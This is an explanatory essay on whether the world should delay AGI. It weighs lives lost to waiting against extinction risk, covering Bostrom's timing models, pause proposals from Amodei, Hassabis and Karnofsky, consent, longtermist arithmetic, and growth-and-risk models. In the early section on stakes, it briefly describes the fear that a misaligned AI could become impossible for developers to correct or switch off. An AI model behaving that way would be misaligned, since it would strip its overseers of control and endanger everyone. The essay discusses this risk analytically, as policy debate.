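# Should the world delay AGI? Lives lost to waiting, the risk of catastrophe, and whether a well-governed world government would slow down

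## The question of whether a united world would slow AI down

The debate over delaying artificial general intelligence is about whether to hold back the most capable AI systems, and for how long. Advocates of delay fear that humans could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Opponents argue that the same machines might save lives, or that rivals would keep developing them anyway. By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China had publicly taken sides.

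### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. He reserves the term for a system with every cognitive ability humans have ("And I mean all"), according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. Benjamin Larsen, who leads work on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, defined AGI more loosely on the Forum's podcast in early 2026, as a system that can do tasks calling for human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. Larsen thought some existing systems could already do this to a degree, but without the generality.

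Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts in virtually every field. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) defines it as AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". Transformative AI is defined by its effects instead of its abilities, and includes any AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford GSB (2026) that he expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, has argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI need not be superintelligent to be transformative or dangerous.

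A slowdown is any deliberate delay. A pause stops progress for a time, pacing limits its speed, and a ban stops it with no end date. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for pacing, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after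 a very long delay.

### What is at stake on each side

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to yield cures for all diseases and therapies that restore youthful vigour to old people. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He is impatient partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If either of them is roughly right, each year of delay means that people will die whom medicine would otherwise have saved. Their number has to be calculated separately, because cures take time to find and to reach patients, and there are some deaths that medicine cannot prevent.

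Building AI might also end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The usual fear is that developers will lose control of a system more capable than they are. Its goals would turn out to differ from the ones they intended, and by the time they noticed, they could no longer correct it or switch it off. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, put the chance of a world run by such misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrived soon, on roughly the path of that time. Others fall near both ends of that range. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster almost certain, while Hassabis called the technical problem very tractable, provided researchers have the time and space to solve it. People usually survive their policy mistakes and learn from them, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake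 that caused extinction.

### The thought experiment

Suppose one competent, accountable world government controlled all AI development and feared no rival. Would it go slower than the world goes now?

Today's pace of AI development is poor evidence of what anybody thinks best. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted very capable AI within a year or two and Hassabis within five to ten. Amodei preferred the longer timeline, saying "I wish we had five to 10 years". He said Anthropic could not simply slow down to match it because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. Someone in that position may race while believing that the race is a mistake. Imagining a united world removes the rivals and leaves the ethical question of how much risk to accept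 for how much benefit, and when.

Calling the government well-governed assumes that it knows how likely a launch today would be to end in catastrophe and how fast further research is reducing that likelihood. It also assumes that the government serves everyone, so it cannot favour the shareholders of AI companies or the citizens of one country. The government must be able to enforce a delay everywhere, including in secret laboratories, and to end the delay. If it could stop AI but never agree to restart it, the delay would become a ban, and the daily deaths would continue after the reason for waiting had gone.

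Even if such a government would wait, no actual policy follows from that, because none comes with those four powers. Karnofsky, who favoured a full global pause, was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might restrict large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress jumped once the restriction lapsed. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support, meant to last until scientists could convincingly bound the risk, would probably be good even with weak enforcement at first. He thought a pause by US executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and there was a good chance that the next president would reverse it. The thought experiment cannot distinguish between these two pauses, or settle whether anyone should want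 a world government, which could bring serious dangers of its own.

Opponents of a pause often say that China would ignore it or that companies would cheat, and advocates can reply by proposing better inspections and tighter control of chips. But if a world government with perfect enforcement and no rivals would still press ahead, better enforcement would not justify a pause, because waiting itself would do more harm than good. Advocates could still argue that a world government might hurry carefully while competing companies hurry carelessly, so a pause could be worth having if it took the work away from careless developers. That argument supports changing who builds AI and how, but it doesn't show that extra time alone would justify a delay.

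### People who say a coordinated world would go slower

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* comes closest to answering this question. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines slowdowns that bind every relevant actor, that decision-makers can start and stop rationally, and that have no side effects beyond the lost time. His best guess is that a world that could slow down this way would show "significant (read: multi-year) restraint" on superintelligence while researchers learned how to make it safe. His main doubt is that other dangers that safe superintelligence would have relieved, such as engineered pandemics, might grow during the wait.

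At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, as Robert Wright reported in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. Hassabis then described his long-standing wish for an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that would take the final steps to AGI jointly and rigorously. He also said of a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West that "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", a remark reprinted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). On stage with Amodei that week, he was milder, suggesting that "a slightly slower pace" might be good and would require coordination.

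Karnofsky had been blunter in 2023: "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". In his hypothetical, everyone shares his view of the risks, and governments stop general improvements in AI, along with the production of the most useful chips and the algorithmic research that would contribute to those improvements. The pause lifts once it is clear how to go somewhat further "with negligible catastrophic risk", and returns before the next dangerous step. He thought this could plausibly take decades or more. In July 2025, by then an Anthropic employee, he still told 80,000 Hours that "it would be ideal if the world would move a lot slower" (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*).

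Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that a world "unified around the priority of minimizing global catastrophic risk" could cut the risk significantly further with a long and well-enforced global pause. Anthropic also wrote, in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*), that slowing the technology to gain time "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause*, 2026). The company added that, given working verification systems, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.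 Gizmodo, in *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*, thought this commitment half-hearted.

Wright, who admired Hassabis's answer, noted that it is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree. Karnofsky and Christiano each imagine a world that already shares their priorities, and a world that puts catastrophic risk first will naturally slow down to reduce it. A government that served everyone would also answer to people who think the danger is remote and to people who are dying now. Karnofsky himself insists that many of those building AI do not secretly want to slow down. Neither he, in his 2023 post, nor Hassabis, in his reply to Chang, weighed the deaths a delay would cause against the risk it would remove. Carlsmith's answer is the most useful of these because he did weigh them and still favored years of restraint.

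### Whose lives count

"Serves everyone" leaves open who everyone is. Consider a couple who would make good parents and who decide, for no pressing reason, not to have a child. Has anyone lost out? On a person-affecting view, nobody has. Only benefits and harms to particular people count, and the child who would have been happy does not exist to be deprived. On an impersonal view the happy life that might have been lived is a real consideration, even though the couple's own choice decides whether anyone lives it. (The couple may have excellent reasons on the other side. Holding the impersonal view does not commit anyone to telling them to have children.)

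That disagreement can change the answer for AI, even though most people can ignore it in daily life. Bostrom applies the person-affecting view to people now alive. They would die early in an AI catastrophe, but many of them would also die early if the delay were long, and he finds that the best wait is usually a matter of years at most. On the impersonal view, extinction would also prevent every later generation, potentially a vastly larger number of people, so a few decades of waiting look like a small sacrifice if they make extinction less likely. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, though he notes that his 2003 paper had already shown how that view could justify very long delays. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people in a decision of this kind. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had put the choice more neutrally in 2018. They wrote that humanity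 should reach its potential eventually, and preferably soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of the benefits, with the weight on each depending on the decision-maker's values.

### How the debate reached December 2026

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study AI and its ethics, objected to the letter because they thought it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored the misuse of AI already under way.

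Anthropic's early safety policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was that the level of risk depends on what all the leading developers do. The June post about a coordinated slowdown followed, and on 12 September Amodei called for pacing, with the support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis. Governments were less supportive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei then published a second essay, maintaining that the right choices can make the risks very small. In an early December review,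 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that even the standard Anthropic holds up for others is "woefully inadequate".

Even people who assume there are no rivals divide into three camps. Some would build AGI soon, for the sake of those who will otherwise die before it arrives. Others would wait until the risk is very small, as Karnofsky's step-by-step pause would require, even if that took decades. A third camp would move quickly until the most dangerous stage and slow down only then. Bostrom's view combines the first and third. He calculates that speed is better for people now alive, but under many of his assumptions the best course includes a brief pause between reaching AGI and fully deploying it.

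## The case for building AGI soon to save people now alive

People who want AGI soon base their case on the fact that, without some large advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades. This would be true even in a united world. Bostrom has made the fullest version of the case, partly in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

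### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which several writers have used and which suggests that humanity is safe as long as it declines to play. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but slowly rising chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation brings a much higher chance of dying at once, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. The right choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. Waiting for the better surgeon corresponds to delaying AGI while researchers make it safer.

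Delaying AGI is dangerous, just as refusing the operation is. The analogy is less apt in another respect, because a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed AGI launch would kill the people who accepted the risk, their children, and billions of others who never agreed to it.

Bostrom accepts that AGI would also be less urgent if there were another way to treat ageing. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most of them could expect to live long enough to benefit. A commenter on the forum version of his paper complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far, but he gave no number. He thought there was a decent chance that cryonics (freezing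 the dead in the hope of reviving them later) already preserves people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Whether launching lengthens the average life depends on the chance that it kills everyone immediately, and on how long people would live with superintelligence and without it.

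For life without it, Bostrom starts from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73 and a median age a little over 30, and rounds the difference to 40 years. For life with it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the yearly risk of death that healthy people in their early twenties have in rich countries. That risk is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent. When the risk of death stays the same every year, the average remaining life is one divided by the risk, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. (Half of the people would die within about 970 years, while a lucky few would live for many thousands.) Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

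(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proved untreatable, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

A better life after the launch raises the limit again. Bostrom gives life before and after AGI the quality weights q₀ and q₁, and writes the yearly risks of death as m₀ and m₁. The general condition is

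x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The highest risks that still leave people better off on average are then as follows.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Quality of life hardly matters if people stand to gain 1,400 years, because the added time outweighs everything else, but it matters a great deal if they stand to gain 20 years, and nobody can measure it in advance.

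Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. He also considers the figure conservative, since superintelligence might prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people today. The model assumes an answer to the separate question of whether AI would cure ageing at all. In the paper, Bostrom called it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version he called it "plausible", which is more fitting because the result depends so heavily on an assumption.

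The average also depends on everyone receiving the treatment. One commenter imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000. This is a serious worry about private companies, but less so about a world government that serves everyone, because such a government could insist on sharing the medicine.

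Death is the worst outcome in the model because Bostrom assigns a positive value to life after a launch in every case. The forum post *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists this among the paper's main weaknesses, and gives the permanent victory of one's political enemies as an example of a bad ending that ordinary voters can imagine. Commenters on the paper feared that a few powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude. Any real chance of a future worse than death would lower the limit.

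### Who gains from haste

Age makes almost no difference in the go/no-go model. By the same arithmetic, a child with 75 years ahead gains from a launch if the risk of catastrophe is below about 95 per cent, and an 85-year-old with six years left gains if it is below 99.6 per cent. Their interests diverge once waiting is possible. The child would probably live to see a safer launch in twenty years, but the 85-year-old almost certainly would not. People whose lives are going badly also have reason to hurry, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want AGI earlier than people who are comfortable and secure.

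Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that a government with this view should move faster toward AGI than one that added up everyone's years of life equally. This applies to poor countries too. Their people are younger, but in the poorest countries they still have fewer years left on average than people in the richest, because life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower.

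Old people have few years left but have already lived many, so it is less obvious that they count as badly off. Bostrom does not think the years someone has already lived should weaken their claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible to him that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far, and he finds it more reasonable to compare whole lifespans. On recent trends, people now around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans in rich countries, because the young will benefit from decades of further medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. Giving priority to people with shorter total lifespans would therefore also favour speed in those countries, though Bostrom is unsure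 about poor countries, where many infants die.

The "full cup" view of lifespan would reverse the argument. It holds that a life is complete at about seventy, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth very little. The old would have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the decades they still need for a complete life. A government that held this view and gave priority to the worst-off would side with the young and wait significantly longer.

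Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what now comes with it, such as pain, illness and loneliness. People of seventy might want to go on living as much as anyone if they had youthful health and still had their friends. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, even in hospital. But the patients were only weighing months of life against better health, and nobody asked them whether a thousand extra years would justify risking their grandchildren's lives.

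The age of the people in charge could also influence the decision. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes Western politics as something of a gerontocracy, whose leaders would have an extra incentive to rush. An earlier paper, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom also worries that if the people who decide are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may find its own reasons to put off the launch. He thinks competition would probably prevent this today, but that the danger is greater when a single international body controls the timing.

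### Whether a pause harms people

When campaigners called for a moratorium in 2023, some people objected that the terminally ill could not wait for one to end. They hoped AI could speed up medicine by supplying many more researchers. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical scientists. AI systems able to do all of their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more, and a cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 might come within years. Trials and manufacturing would slow this down, but even a modest acceleration would save many of the about five million children under five who die every year.

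Some people accept all this and still want to go slowly. One essayist who set out the case has grandparents in their nineties, and thinks that hastening advanced AI may be their best chance of living for more than a few more years. But the essayist favours slowing down, because humanity could not recover from the worst catastrophes. A reader who thought about the question while their wife was dying reached the same conclusion.

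Others think the deaths count decisively against a pause. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, one supporter wrote that pausing AI would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people, including the readers' own parents. Another commenter objected that a delayed cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm, and argued that people sue the factory that gave them cancer but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The supporter replied that the patient is dead in either case, and that a government which blocks medical progress by force is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating.

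The supporter is right that deaths from waiting count, whatever anyone calls them, when a world government compares policies. But the same reasoning makes the government responsible for a launch that goes wrong. The supporter also admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. That is a far more modest position than accepting any risk below 97 per cent, and many people who want to wait would agree with it if they thought the risk was low.

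### Killing 97 per cent to extend the lives of the rest

Bostrom notes in a footnote that x can also be the expected fraction of the population that dies, rather than the chance that everyone dies. A commenter built an objection on this. Suppose a government could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97 per cent. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal passes the go/no-go test. Almost anyone would find it horrifying. But the commenter argued that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse for somebody who cares even slightly about future generations, because the deal would leave some 240 million people to rebuild and the gamble would usually leave nobody.

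Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to say the model shows that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable". On its stated assumptions, the model shows only that building AGI raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and it does not account for how the extra years are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Egalitarians may also object to the deal because it would leave some people with far longer lives than others, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

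The commenter was not satisfied, because even in Bostrom's models that allow waiting, the launch date that maximises life expectancy can carry a high risk of catastrophe. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by 5 per cent a year, launching on that date still has a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress would do more to justify a bystander's choice than a world government's, because a government in control of all AI development would have to decide to launch, knowing the odds. His point about inequality is a fair reason to dislike a deal in which 97 of every hundred people die, but it doesn't make a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone any better. Expected life-years are the same in both cases, so anyone who thinks the gamble is worse needs a reason other than life expectancy.

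### Risk aversion

Few people would flip a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. In his later models, Bostrom therefore values each added year a little less than the one before. The value of a life of L years is proportional to L^(1 − γ), where a higher γ means more caution. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical value from research in health economics. In the go/no-go model, this lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

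People with that value of γ are still fairly bold. They refuse a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining life, but accept if winning would make it slightly more than two and a half times as long. Someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of dying today if the other outcome were living a little over 100 more years. Probably few people would take that gamble.

Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, a life with a constant yearly risk of death m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) years of present life. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth about 18 years, one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, and the limit falls to 44 per cent. In Bostrom's table for that rate, if safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately when the risk is 20 per cent and never to launch when it is 50 per cent. If life after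 the launch is twice as good, the limit rises back to about 72 per cent. The figure of 97 per cent therefore depends on people valuing a year in the thirty-fifth century as much as next year. Perhaps they should, but a government accountable to them would have to consider that many don't.

### Consent

Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper infuriated him, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He calls Bostrom's statement that he will consider only existing people a "deniability clause", which he thinks lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the conclusion when somebody objects. Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks most people would not accept a 95 per cent chance, or even a 1 per cent chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000,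 and would find it absurd to be asked.

Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he dreads the thought of policymakers reading it.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit had raised some of the same complaints in the comments. Bostrom replied there that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can inform that decision no matter who should make it. He said he was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies, and would not argue that concern for existing people alone is the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. Kulveit predicted that people would repeat the surgery metaphor and forget the qualifications, and Bostrom conceded that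 this was plausible.

The paper states that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and Bostrom asked readers on the forum LessWrong not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström is therefore wrong to treat the results as policy recommendations, though Bostrom makes the mistake easy to make. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy holds only on one moral view.

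An accountable world government could adopt Häggström's test and put the launch to a vote, and voters could consider Bostrom's argument. The healthy and the dying would still have conflicting interests. A healthy majority could choose decades of delay, and the people who died in the meantime would not have consented to that either.

### Children, parents and the survival of humanity

Some people care more about their families than about their own lifespans. An old woman who would gain from an early launch might prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom accepts this, but points out that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and might accept a riskier launch to save them. He thinks these two effects roughly cancel out.

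That reply does not cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead. Habryka regards a theory that ignores this wish as "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for a very small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments, at least, behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on storing nuclear waste safely than on amenities for people now alive, and they leave large debts to later generations. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

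Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends as long as everyone now alive is happy until then. This seems right, and even a little concern for the future changes the result. One reader reran Bostrom's basic waiting model, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about themselves would do best to launch after eight months, and could expect to live another 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and could still expect to live another 1,008. In every combination of risk and safety progress the reader tried, the launch moved back by at least four years, and in many by 10 to 20.

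## The case for waiting until the risk is very small

People who would give up a tenth of their remaining lives for all later generations still put themselves well ahead of those generations. Many advocates of a long delay give future people far more weight, because there could be so many of them. They also argue that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent, and that a few developers have no right to risk everyone else's lives. A person can accept any of these arguments and reject the others.

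### The size of the future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers around one star could run 10²⁵ human minds at once, and those around all the stars 10³⁸. If each simulated life lasts a century, humanity loses 10³⁸ possible lives for every century of delay, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second.

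Bostrom's lower estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether a simulated mind would be a person. It assumes that ten billion people could live around an average star, which would give the supercluster room for 10²³. Each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Despite figures like these, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to bring about as much well-being as possible, should put safety first, because a delay loses only the start of a very long future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled galaxies would support the same number of people every year for a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then add ten million years on average, so it would be worth a delay of almost that long. Bostrom put the acceptable delay at over ten million years because galaxies last for several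 billion. By the same arithmetic, waiting one more year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion.

The argument depends on counting people who may never exist, whom a person-affecting view leaves out. This difference in who counts is the main reason Bostrom gave such different advice in 2003 and 2026. In 2003 he also considered the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, he wrote, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He considered that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else. He also thought it overconfident to put the chance of living that long below 1 per cent. Those who did might enjoy billions of years of experience, so someone who cared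 only about existing people would want to reach that future quickly as well as safely.

A government unsure which view to take could not easily compromise, because even if it gave possible people only a millionth of the weight of existing ones, 10³⁸ lives a century would still outweigh everything else. Many people distrust any method in which one enormous number determines every decision. The same reasoning implies that a person should hand their wallet to a stranger who promises to create 10³⁸ happy lives with it, even if the stranger has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being able to do so.

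This objection is much more convincing against the last part of a very long wait than against the first. If the launch risk is 10 per cent and some years of research would halve it, the probabilities are not tiny. The numbers need not be vast either. Suppose people never leave Earth, ten billion of them live in each century, and humanity lasts only another 10,000 years. One percentage point of extinction risk then means an average loss of ten billion future lives, about as many as die in 160 years at the present rate. But once research had brought the risk down to one in a million, by Bostrom's arithmetic another year's delay would still be worthwhile for an improvement of a few parts in a billion, which no scientist could measure.

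The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* also argues that, outside debates about AI, people rarely base decisions on what might happen over billions of years, because nobody can predict it. That is a good reason to ignore the distant effects of a housing policy, but it is easy to predict that if humanity went extinct, there would be no people in the year 10,000. It is harder to predict what would replace them. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. If an AI that displaced humanity settled the galaxies and had experiences worth having, the loss would be smaller than his figures suggest.

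A future of a billion years also requires humanity's yearly risk of destroying itself to fall close to zero. If that risk stayed at 0.1 per cent, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years, and reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten years instead of ten million. (Discounting the future has a similar effect. At a steady 1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth only 100 years of the present, and the same reduction justifies a delay of about one year.) Bostrom's argument therefore depends on what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, that today's dangers are unusually high and will pass. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this hypothesis. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the best argument for it comes from economic models in which societies take more risks while they are growing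 and spend more on safety once they are rich.

### Learning before launching

Launching AGI can't be undone, so a government that is unsure how dangerous AGI is has a reason to find out first, even if a launch looks worthwhile on what it knows today. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". This argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about other galaxies.

Suppose the government values the world after a successful launch at 100, a world that never builds AGI at 70, and extinction at 0. It thinks a launch is equally likely to carry a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent risk of extinction. Launching now is worth 79 on average, which is better than never launching. Suppose also that ten years of research would reveal the true risk, but launching after the delay would be worth 2 points less than launching now. If the risk is 2 per cent, the government launches and gets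 96. If the risk is 40 per cent, it does not launch and gets 70. Waiting is therefore worth 83 on average, which makes it the best choice. This would remain true as long as the delay reduced the value of launching by less than 10 points.

The information is valuable only because it could change the decision. The government would launch whether the risk was 2 or 10 per cent, so waiting to learn which would achieve nothing unless the research also made AGI safer. Bostrom's go/no-go model is an extreme example, because never launching is worth only about 3 points out of 100 in it. A government with those values would launch even after learning that the risk was 40 per cent.

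A delay also harms some people irreversibly, since someone who dies of cancer in the fifth year of a ten-year pause can't benefit from AGI when the pause ends. A permanent delay would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so the argument for waiting depends on the authority that imposed the delay eventually lifting it.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Something else could destroy civilisation during the wait. Natural disasters are unlikely to do so. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the yearly chance that one will wipe out humanity at less than one in 870,000. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are more dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, assumes that the risk of man-made existential catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year today, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas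 Stern. At that rate, the risk is 2 per cent over a 20-year delay and nearly 10 per cent over a century. If a successful AGI would end these other dangers, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from launching AGI by more than the risk added by the delay. If AGI would not end them, humanity faces them whether or not it waits, so they are no reason to hurry.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of long-run survival. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were reset enough times, one of these would end in catastrophe. Permanent stagnation is also dangerous because the risk accumulates. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has only an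 even chance of lasting 700 years.

Their simplest model gives each level of technology, A, its own yearly risk, δ(A). The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

X is the cumulative risk, which is the danger at each level of technology multiplied by the time the world spends there, added up over all levels. If Ȧ, the speed at which technology advances, doubles throughout a dangerous range, the world spends half as long in that range. The range then adds half as much to X, even though the danger arrives sooner. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed, though moving faster may bring it forward.

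Wealth adds to the effect. In a fuller version of the model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. A poor society gives up little, but it gives up more as it gets richer, because additional consumption means less to its people and they have more to lose. The yearly risk therefore rises for a time and later falls. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that grows and then shrinks as countries get richer. Thorstad had objected that consumption drove the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the risk directly, and the risk still eventually falls, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough.

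Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) simulate a world that starts in 1949. Its yearly risk peaks around 2049, and from today it has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same figures, halting all technology for ten years would lower it by a similar amount. If those ten years also reduced the risk of launching AGI from 10 to 8 per cent, humanity's overall chance of survival would still rise. In their December 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rules out stagnation as the safest course, but delaying one technology would fall far short of stagnation.

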